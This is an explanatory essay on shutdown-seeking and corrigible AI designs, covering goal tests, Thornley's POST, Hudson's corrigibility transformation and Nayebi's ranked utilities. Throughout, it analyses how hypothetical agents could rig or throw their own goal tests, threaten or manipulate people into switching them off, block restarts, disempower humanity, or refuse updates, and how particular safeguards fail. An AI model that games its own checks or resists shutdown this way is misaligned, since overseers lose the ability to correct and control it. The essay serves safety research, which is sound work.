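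The safeguard works if the agent takes h to mean whatever the test reports. If h instead depends on the kitchen, the command doesn't make h false. Using it would have an expected value of only 0.3 × 16 = 4.8, so the agent would still rather smash the kettle. The designers could make every shutdown worth 16, whether h is true or false. But then even an agent with a perfectly specified h would shut down immediately, because an honest test is worth only 11.8.

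Designers can at least leave the agent harmless ways to fail the test. For example, they could let it add requirements to q but not delete any, which blocks one way of rigging the test and leaves open one way of throwing it. An agent that wants to fail but can't bring that about itself is more dangerous, because it may do harm so that people will stop it.

The agent might also do more than stop, to prevent a restart. After a fail, the designers are supposed to rework the goal, and they will probably want to run the agent again. If shutdown is worth 16 only when it lasts, and the agent expects a 50% chance of a restart, preventing the restart is worth 8 to it. A commenter on the LessWrong draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* pointed out that an AI built to want permanent shutdown may have an incentive to disempower humanity first, so that nobody can revive it.

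Temporary shutdown has drawbacks as well. The published version of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, notes that an AI might set up cyber defences before it shuts down, to stop people from disabling it permanently while it is off. This is more likely if it has a second goal to pursue once it is running again. Training might also produce an AI that tries to shut down as many times as possible. Gillen's designers could count only the first shutdown after a fail and ignore everything after it. This suits his agent quite well, because g is worth nothing to it once h is false, so it has little to pursue after a restart.

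### Agents that want only to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose to make shutdown the AI's only final goal. Such an AI would normally be useless, so they put it in an "unfriendly environment", where it can't shut down without help. For example, designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack its codes, and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. The AI then works for people because that is its easiest way to reach the button.

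Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits. The first is that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as the AI's use of computation falling below a threshold, and could train for it by giving the AI a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the AI might come to value the button itself, and disable the button's connection to the power so that it can keep pressing.

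The second benefit is that a shutdown goal limits what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment, where an agent keeps using resources to become surer of success, as in the cauldron example. An AI that has shut down can't do anything further, so it could entrench only beforehand. It is also less likely to be wrong about whether it has succeeded, because an AI that is still thinking can be certain that it hasn't shut down. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that expects only one attempt at shutting down and so wants to disempower people first, but they reply that people might block such a plan, so a straightforward attempt would be more reliable.

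The third benefit is that the goal works as a tripwire. An AI that learns to hack will use the skill to open the safe and shut down. Designers who are worried about hacking don't have to monitor the AI for it, because the AI has its own reason to set off the tripwire.

The first benefit matters most for Gillen, who relies on designers being able to specify shutdown correctly as a fallback. Gwern, a commenter on the draft, argued that shutdown is harder to specify than it looks for systems built on language models. Such a system may consist of many separate model calls, each of which ends within moments anyway. It may also have modified copies running elsewhere, or train a new model as part of its work, and it is unclear which of these the AI would have to stop. Goldstein and Robinson answered that an AI with human-level general intelligence would probably have some representation of what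 counts as itself. In the published paper, they mention the danger that an AI might count all its copies as itself and try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off.

Training might also teach an agent to value the steps towards shutdown, when its designers wanted it to value shutdown itself. The agent may then stay on so that it can keep collecting reward for those steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes this kind of error, in which an agent confuses what is valuable in itself with what leads to it.

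### Manipulation and threats

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a dilemma in which the AI is unsafe if its manipulation harms people and useless if people give in and keep switching it off.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that manipulation is one example of a general difficulty, that of building the unfriendly environment correctly. Designers who get it wrong can learn from the failure and try again, because the AI ends up switched off. Suppose people ask for cute pictures of animals and the AI produces disturbing ones so that they will turn it off. They can plan to shut the next version down slowly if it misbehaves, cutting its computation until it is still barely on but can no longer manipulate anyone. Doing the task then becomes the better way to reach its goal of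 being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson think a decisive objection would have to show that no effective unfriendly environment is possible, and they doubt that anyone could easily show this.

This reply depends on the failures doing little harm, as with disturbing pictures. The most serious criticism, which another commenter made on the draft, concerns AIs that threaten or carry out something much worse. The commenter compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building. The first wants $100 for a staples factory. People will respond by trying to switch it off, which would stop it from making staples, so it has a reason not to make the threat. The second wants people to switch it off. Their usual defence gives it what it wants, so the threat carries no such risk. People also have more reason to give in to the second AI, because it can't carry out the threat once it is off, whereas the staples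 AI might take the money and blow up the building anyway.

The commenter added that such an AI may do better by causing real harm than by threatening it, as long as it could cause more if left running. Somebody replied that people should commit to immediately shutting down any AI that makes a plausible threat. This would make the AI useless in the short term but would pressure developers to align the next one better. The reply is more convincing about threats than about actual harm, because an AI that has already blown up a building gives people even more reason to switch it off.

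The LessWrong draft suggested another defence that the published paper leaves out. Designers could distinguish a "happy" shutdown from a "sad" one, give the AI the goal of reaching the happy one and avoiding the sad one, and respond to misbehaviour with the sad one. This would weaken the incentive to threaten people, provided the designers could deliver the sad shutdown before the AI did any damage.

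### An agent that runs its own test

Goldstein and Robinson's AI is useful only because it can't easily shut down, and the barriers that keep it working might also lead it to threaten people. Gillen's agent doesn't need those barriers. If h is uninfluenceable, the agent works whenever it expects its goal to be sound, even if it could easily shut down. If h is manipulable and the agent can change it by editing a file, the agent doesn't need to upset anyone. The manipulation objection is therefore weaker against the escape valve, except where the agent has to change h through the outside world or where security measures prevent it from throwing the test.

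The tripwire also carries over. An agent may test honestly for months because it hasn't found the mistake in h. When it finds the mistake, it starts rigging the test if s is low but shuts down if s is high. Conitzer points out that people may have become extremely dependent on the AI by the time of such a late shutdown, so he prefers barriers that an AI gets past either immediately or never.

Slow shutdown, however, could make Gillen's agent less safe. The designers can't tell whether the agent threw a failed test, so they would have to impose the slow shutdown after every fail. If this lowered the value of shutdown from 16 to 8, an agent with V = 10 and a manipulable h would start rigging the test.

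Trying again also carries a risk. Conitzer has set out what a proof of safety would have to assume:

- Below every dangerous level of capability is a lower level at which an AI can already reach its off switch.
- People try out an AI somewhere between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI presses the switch immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

Under these assumptions, nobody builds a dangerous AI, but Conitzer stresses that the assumptions are strong. The first assumption may be easier to satisfy with a goal test, since an AI probably needs less skill to edit a stored requirement than to deceive a person. The last one depends on people, who may respond to a shutdown by making shutdown harder to reach the next time.

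If 30% of goals are faulty, five independently written goals will all fail an honest test only about 0.2% of the time, so five straight failures suggest that the agent is throwing the test. Gillen's designers might be similarly tempted to conclude that they set s too high and to lower it until the agent starts working. But if the agent can manipulate h without losing any utility, it throws the test at every s above 10 and rigs it at every s below 10. Once s is low enough for the agent to make coffee, it is therefore rigging the test, and the designers would think they had fixed the problem.

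## Alternatives to balancing the two values

When an agent can influence its own test and loses nothing by tampering, any shutdown value other than V gives it a reason to rig or throw the test. Designers could avoid this by building an agent that doesn't compare passing with failing. They could also let the agent refuse to shut down, but reward it so that it gains nothing by refusing. A third option is to rank respect for shutdown above the task, so that no gain in V can outweigh it. Researchers developed these ideas for shutdown buttons and goal updates, so each needs some adapting to fit a goal test.

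### Leaving passing and failing unranked

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, John Wentworth works backwards from how people want an agent with a shutdown button to behave. They want it to spend resources on getting better outcomes while the button is unpressed, but never on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed.

In the coffee example, A1 is instant coffee, A2 is fresh coffee and B1 is shutdown. The agent should give up a little to get A2 instead of A1, but nothing to swap either coffee for B1 or B1 for either coffee. As in Thornley's argument about A and A+, the agent can't value B1 exactly as much as both coffees, because it prefers A2 to A1. It must therefore have a preference gap between B1 and at least one of the coffees, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor counts the two as equal.

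A small improvement to one option breaks a tie but does not close a gap. If coffee and shutdown are both worth exactly 10, adding a biscuit worth 0.1 to the coffee makes the agent prefer coffee. An agent with a gap in effect keeps one score for what happens after a pass and another for what happens after a fail, and it has no way to compare the two, even after the biscuit raises the first from 10 to 10.1.

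In the comments on *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Thornley proposed that Gillen's agent should have no preference between any two outcomes that differ in whether its plan passes. His more general condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that last equally long before shutdown, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A fail normally ends the run early, so POST usually rules out preferences between passing and failing. His proposal for Gillen's agent is safer for a goal test, because shutting down slowly after a fail might take as long as getting coffee quickly after a pass, and POST would then allow the agent to prefer one to the other.

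Thornley adds a rule called Timestep Dominance, which he explains in a comment on Wentworth's post. Roughly, the agent must not choose an option if another does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Suppose an agent earns 1 in its first step and, if it is still running, 2 in its second. Blocking the shutdown button would reduce its first-step earnings to 0 but make a second step more likely.

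| | Total if shutdown comes after one step | Total if it comes after two |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 |

Leaving the button alone is better in both columns, so the agent does so no matter how much blocking it would raise the chance of a second step.

The same reasoning applies to simple tampering with a goal test. Rigging lowers the agent's payoff by c whether it passes or fails, and its only benefit is to make passes more common. An agent that follows Thornley's rule doesn't count that as a gain, so it won't rig the test, however small c is and however far V rises above s. But c must be greater than zero. Thornley expects that resisting shutdown will always use some time, energy or computation.

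Gillen's complaint that utility indifference is unnatural and creates other problems applies to any design that avoids preferences between shutdown and continuing. One such problem arises when the agent fails its test. Unlike Gillen's agent, an agent with no preference between shutting down and pursuing g has no reason to do either, and Thornley would expect it to choose at random. This doesn't matter for a button that cuts the power, but a goal test would need an external switch that shuts the agent down automatically when it fails.

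### Training for neutrality

Wentworth suspects that an ordinary reward, which is a single number, can't teach an agent to have preference gaps. Thornley's method instead trains the agent to choose at random between runs of different lengths, which a reward can teach. The agent gets less reward when it repeats a length it has recently chosen, but it can't observe or remember its recent choices.

A simplified case shows why this makes the agent randomize. An agent does two runs and chooses whether each is short or long. It earns 1 for doing as well as possible in a run, except that the second run earns only 0.5 if it is the same length as the first. If the agent always chooses the same length, it earns 1.5 in total. It can't deliberately alternate because it can't remember its first choice. If it chooses each length with probability one half, it has an even chance of avoiding the repeat and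 earns 1.75 on average, which is the most it can expect with any probability.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues used a reward of this type, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, in 2026 experiments that Thorstad describes. They trained deep reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds containing coins, walls and buttons that delay the end of the run. They scored each agent's policy, π, on two measures:

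Neutrality(π) = −Σ P(L = l | π) × log₂ P(L = l | π)

Usefulness(π) = Σ P(L = l | π) × (coins expected at length l) / (most coins one could expect at length l)

If a run can last two or five steps, an agent that chooses each length half the time has a Neutrality of 1. An agent that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

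These scores don't show whether the agents would refuse to give something up for a longer run. Wentworth says that by a lack of preference he means an unwillingness to trade either option for the other, not random choice between them. Only this unwillingness matters for a goal test, and Thornley's case that training agents to choose randomly will also produce it depends on the hypothesis that the two occur together in artificial agents, as they do in people.

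Thorstad objects that the training makes agents less useful, and that the Usefulness score does not show this loss because it compares each run only with other runs of the same length. Suppose a short run leaves time to collect one coin and a long run leaves time for two. An agent that always chooses the long run collects two coins, and a neutral agent collects 1.5 on average, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

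In a goal test, some of this loss is intentional, because designers don't want the agent to try to pass. But a neutral agent would make no effort to prevent a mistaken fail. If its world model counted the cat as a person, so that a sound plan appeared to change the number of people in the house, the agent would have no reason to correct the error.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) raises a different objection, that very unlikely events can dominate the choices of agents that decide as though they can't affect how long they will run. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing but gives passing and failing equal weight. Some preparation would raise its payoff after a pass from 10 to 13 but make its shutdown after a failure less orderly, lowering that payoff from 4 to 3. The preparation raises the agent's equally weighted score from 7 to 8 but lowers its expected payoff under the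 true probabilities from 4.06 to 3.1.

### Exchanging poor passes for good ones

Preference gaps may also fail to stop an agent that plans ahead from manipulating the button. Wentworth describes how an agent could do this without ever preferring pressed to unpressed. In this process, called trammelling, the agent commits to causing a press in some of the worlds where it would have got A1, and to preventing a press in some of the worlds where it would have got B1, so that it gets A2 there. With the right probabilities, presses are as common as before, but A2 outcomes have replaced some A1 outcomes, which the agent counts as an improvement because it prefers A2 to A1.

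One commenter asked why anyone should mind if the probability of a press stays the same. Another answered that people want to decide when the button is pressed, and the agent would press it when they didn't want it pressed and prevent presses they did want.

Thornley replied that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference, but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. Under Timestep Dominance, the agent already prefers leaving the button alone. He accepts that an agent with gaps will sometimes have to act as though it had filled them. Otherwise it might swap fresh coffee for shutdown, then shutdown for instant coffee, and end up with the coffee it likes less. It can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, and Thornley doesn't expect such plans to include resisting shutdown.

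His reply works when tampering makes the agent worse off after both results, but a goal test lets the agent tamper without that drawback. Take the earlier case where a sound goal is worth 10 and one with a loophole is worth 18, and suppose that reversing the test's results reduces the value of the coffee by 1 and doesn't affect the shutdown. Reversing them then raises the agent's payoff after a pass from 10 to 17 and leaves its payoff after a fail at s. Because this is better in one case and no worse in the other, a rule like Timestep Dominance requires the agent to reverse the results, even though it forbids simple rigging.

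As with the mechanical arm, the agent improves its average by changing which worlds it passes the test in. It also gains by testing carelessly, because it can use the computation it saves to pursue g if it passes, and it loses nothing if it fails.

### A request the agent may refuse

Hudson starts by giving the agent a reliable way to refuse an update without penalty, an ability that safety researchers usually try to remove. An update here is a change to the agent's goal, and shutdown counts as one. With every action, the agent also states whether it will accept or reject any update request that arrives.

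Under its original goal, G, the agent would always reject. Hudson therefore replaces the goal with one that pays

R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ if i = accept

and just Q(s, a, reject) if i = reject. In this formula, s is the agent's situation, a is its action and i is its decision about updates. Q(s, a, reject) is the total reward that the agent predicts it would earn under G if it took action a and rejected any update, and δ is a small bonus. The new goal is myopic, meaning that the agent cares only about its immediate reward. But that reward contains a long-term prediction, so the agent plans as far ahead as it did before.

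Suppose people are about to ask the agent to stop. Finishing its task is worth 10, disabling the channel for requests reduces that by 1, and δ is 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the channel alone, reject | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the channel alone, accept | 0 | 10.5 |
| Disable the channel, reject | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the channel, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent could reject a request without penalty, so disabling the channel would be wasted effort. Accepting gives it the same prediction plus a bonus, so it accepts. It receives the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

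The method resembles the compensation term, but Hudson's agent predicts the value it would get if it refused to stop, rather than the average value it gets in worlds where no request comes, so it would gain nothing by building the mechanical arm. The prediction's accuracy also matters less for accepting updates, because any error affects accepting and rejecting equally.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels, provided that the original goal places no value on its own preservation. The agent also performs as well as before until a request arrives, if its environment doesn't respond differently depending on which goal it has. Hudson adds that interfering with the channel must have some downside for the agent, because the new goal doesn't discourage interference that has none.

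Two gridworld experiments tested the idea. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. The agent could disable either tile by pushing a button. Hudson designated one tile a proper shutdown channel and the other an improper one. When the improper tile was already off, the transformed agents accepted the proper shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs, about as often as the signal came. Standard agents accepted it in 8%. Agents that could not reject the signal pushed the button to disable the tile in 80% of runs, so removing the option to reject the signal led them to resist in another way.

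In the second experiment, the agent collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it leave unripe fruit alone. The transformed agents accepted the update in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on how much fruit there was, and standard agents accepted it in about 5%. Hudson also tried paying agents a large reward for being updated. This worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, but the agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for supervised fruit. Like an agent that throws its test, they gave up part of their task to bring about the correction.

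A later version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports similar behaviour in language models that write code. Those models received the transformed goal in their prompts, so the result shows that they can follow such a goal when prompted, but not that training would instil it.

### Treating a fail as the request

A failed goal test can serve as the update request, with shutdown as the new goal. By the figures in the table, an agent that rigs the test scores 9.5 and one that leaves it alone scores 10.5. Throwing the test gains nothing either, because the agent's prediction already assumes that it would ignore a fail. The designers don't have to choose a value for s.

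This agent has no reason to run the test. If it would reject a fail anyway, the result is useless to it. Suppose an honest test uses computation that would otherwise have added 0.3 to the coffee score. Running the test and accepting the result scores 10.2, while skipping the test scores 10.5. So somebody else has to run it. Interfering with the channel must also take a lot of resources, which is difficult to ensure if one small edit can loosen a requirement in q.

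Designers could instead apply the transformation to Gillen's whole conditional goal, "g if h, else shutdown". The prediction then includes the value of knowing h, and the bonus raises the value of an honest test and a rigged one equally. The agent still wants an honest test result, and it now also accepts a shutdown request from people. This covers the case where g passes because the held-back requirements missed a loophole, and the designers arrive to find the neighbours filling the house. The change doesn't help if the agent can manipulate h, because the agent could then secure V by making h true. The transformation wouldn't discourage this unless the test result were itself one of the designated channels.

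The method gives a powerful agent a working way to refuse shutdown and relies on a small bonus to discourage its use. If training fails to instil the bonus, the agent is worse than one with an ordinary off switch. Hudson expects the habit of accepting to form early, because training reinforces it with every action. Gridworld experiments support this for small networks. Hudson also acknowledges that an agent may do permanent damage before anyone sends an update, and a test that runs before the plan starts would reduce that danger.

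### Ranking shutdown above the task

The third design keeps the agent's interest in passing but makes other things count for more. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a paper for a machine-ethics workshop in January 2026, gives an agent five utilities in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for a human's decision, −1 for acting without waiting or for switching itself off.
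2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved, again compared with doing nothing.
5. The task itself, with a utility between −B and B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, in which each weight is smaller than the one before. The weights must also satisfy

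α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) × α₅

where |c_min| is in effect the smallest impact penalty that has to outweigh the task. If B = 10, |c_min| = 0.1 and α₅ = 1, then weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 are large enough. The task can change the total by at most 20, from −10 to 10, and an impact penalty of 0.1 lowers it by 20.1.

In terms of the earlier inequality, Nayebi adds a penalty to c that no difference between V and s can outweigh. The agent can therefore strongly prefer passing to failing and still not tamper with the test. This works only if the task utility is bounded and one of the first four utilities detects the kind of tampering involved.

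### How strong the guarantees are

Nayebi proves that in a single round an ideal agent of this type always waits for the human, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Subject to those, it does the task as well as it can. Real agents would have to learn the utilities, so a second theorem allows for errors. The probability of a violation is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

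Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned total, and ε_ctrl is how far the agent's planning falls short of the best. The three Δs are the amounts by which the weights exceed their required values.

The bound is weak unless the learned utilities are very accurate. Suppose the agent's estimate of its impact is off by up to 0.01. Then ε_model is at least 0.01α₄, while Δ₃, which equals |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅, is less than 0.1α₄. The bound is therefore above 4 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 40%, whatever weights the designers choose. The actual rate of violations could be much lower, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

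A third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. It requires every margin to be greater than 2B_max × γ / (1 − γ), where B_max is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ and γ is the value the agent places on a reward one round later, as a fraction of its value now. The rules for the weights make B_max more than 4.5 times α₄, and the margin Δ₃ is always less than α₄. The requirement therefore holds only if γ / (1 − γ) is less than 1/9, which means γ must be below 0.1. An agent with such a low γ is too impatient for most work that takes several steps. The bound on violations is also multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. With γ below 0.1, this factor is more than 11,000 after five rounds.

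Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break these rules after someone has altered its values. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and that might be enough for a goal test, since the agent has to tamper before the result comes out.

### Influence before there is a result

Obedience does little to protect a test that is still running, because the agent has no instruction to obey yet. An agent that loosens q and then waits for the result still counts as fully deferential. Requiring the agent to keep its off switch working doesn't penalize this either, since the switch still works and would shut the agent down after a fail. Truthfulness rules out a false report about q, but not editing q without mentioning it.

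That leaves low impact. Nayebi suggests including among this measure's goals the chance that something outside the agent switches it off, so that raising or lowering this chance counts against the agent. (The formula uses the highest chance that any behaviour of the environment could produce. Designers of a goal test would have to use the actual chance of a fail instead, since a rigged test might leave a fail possible but unlikely.) If this is one of three goals with equal weight, rigging the test by d = 0.3 gives an impact penalty of 0.1, which lowers the total by 20.1, more than the agent could ever gain from the coffee. Throwing the test by the same amount gives the same penalty.

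But if the agent runs its own test, the comparison with doing nothing gives the wrong answer. An agent that does nothing doesn't run the test, so its chance of failing is zero. Running an honest test raises that chance to 0.3 and lowers the agent's total by 20.1. Skipping the test, or rigging it so that it always passes, carries no penalty, so the ranking would push the agent towards the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

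To avoid this, designers would need a separate program that runs the test on schedule whatever the agent does, so that the test also has a 30% chance of returning a fail if the agent does nothing. Nayebi relies on a similar separation in the example of an agent that proposes a flawed sensor. The agent gets a penalty because its surroundings, not its policy, determine what would have happened otherwise. Something outside the agent would also have to shut it down, since the top-ranked utility penalizes an agent that switches itself off.

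Even with a separate program, if a test is equally likely to return a pass or a fail, an agent can reverse its results without changing the chance of a fail. To catch this, the designers would have to include the test's accuracy among the goals the agent must not disturb, and they would need a way to measure that accuracy independently of the test.

Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit overall has a related gap. It assumes a vigilant human, who switches the agent off whenever the task looks worse than shutdown given what the human has seen and heard. If a goal test replaces the human, the guarantee instead assumes that the test fails every goal worse than shutdown, which is false of a rigged test.
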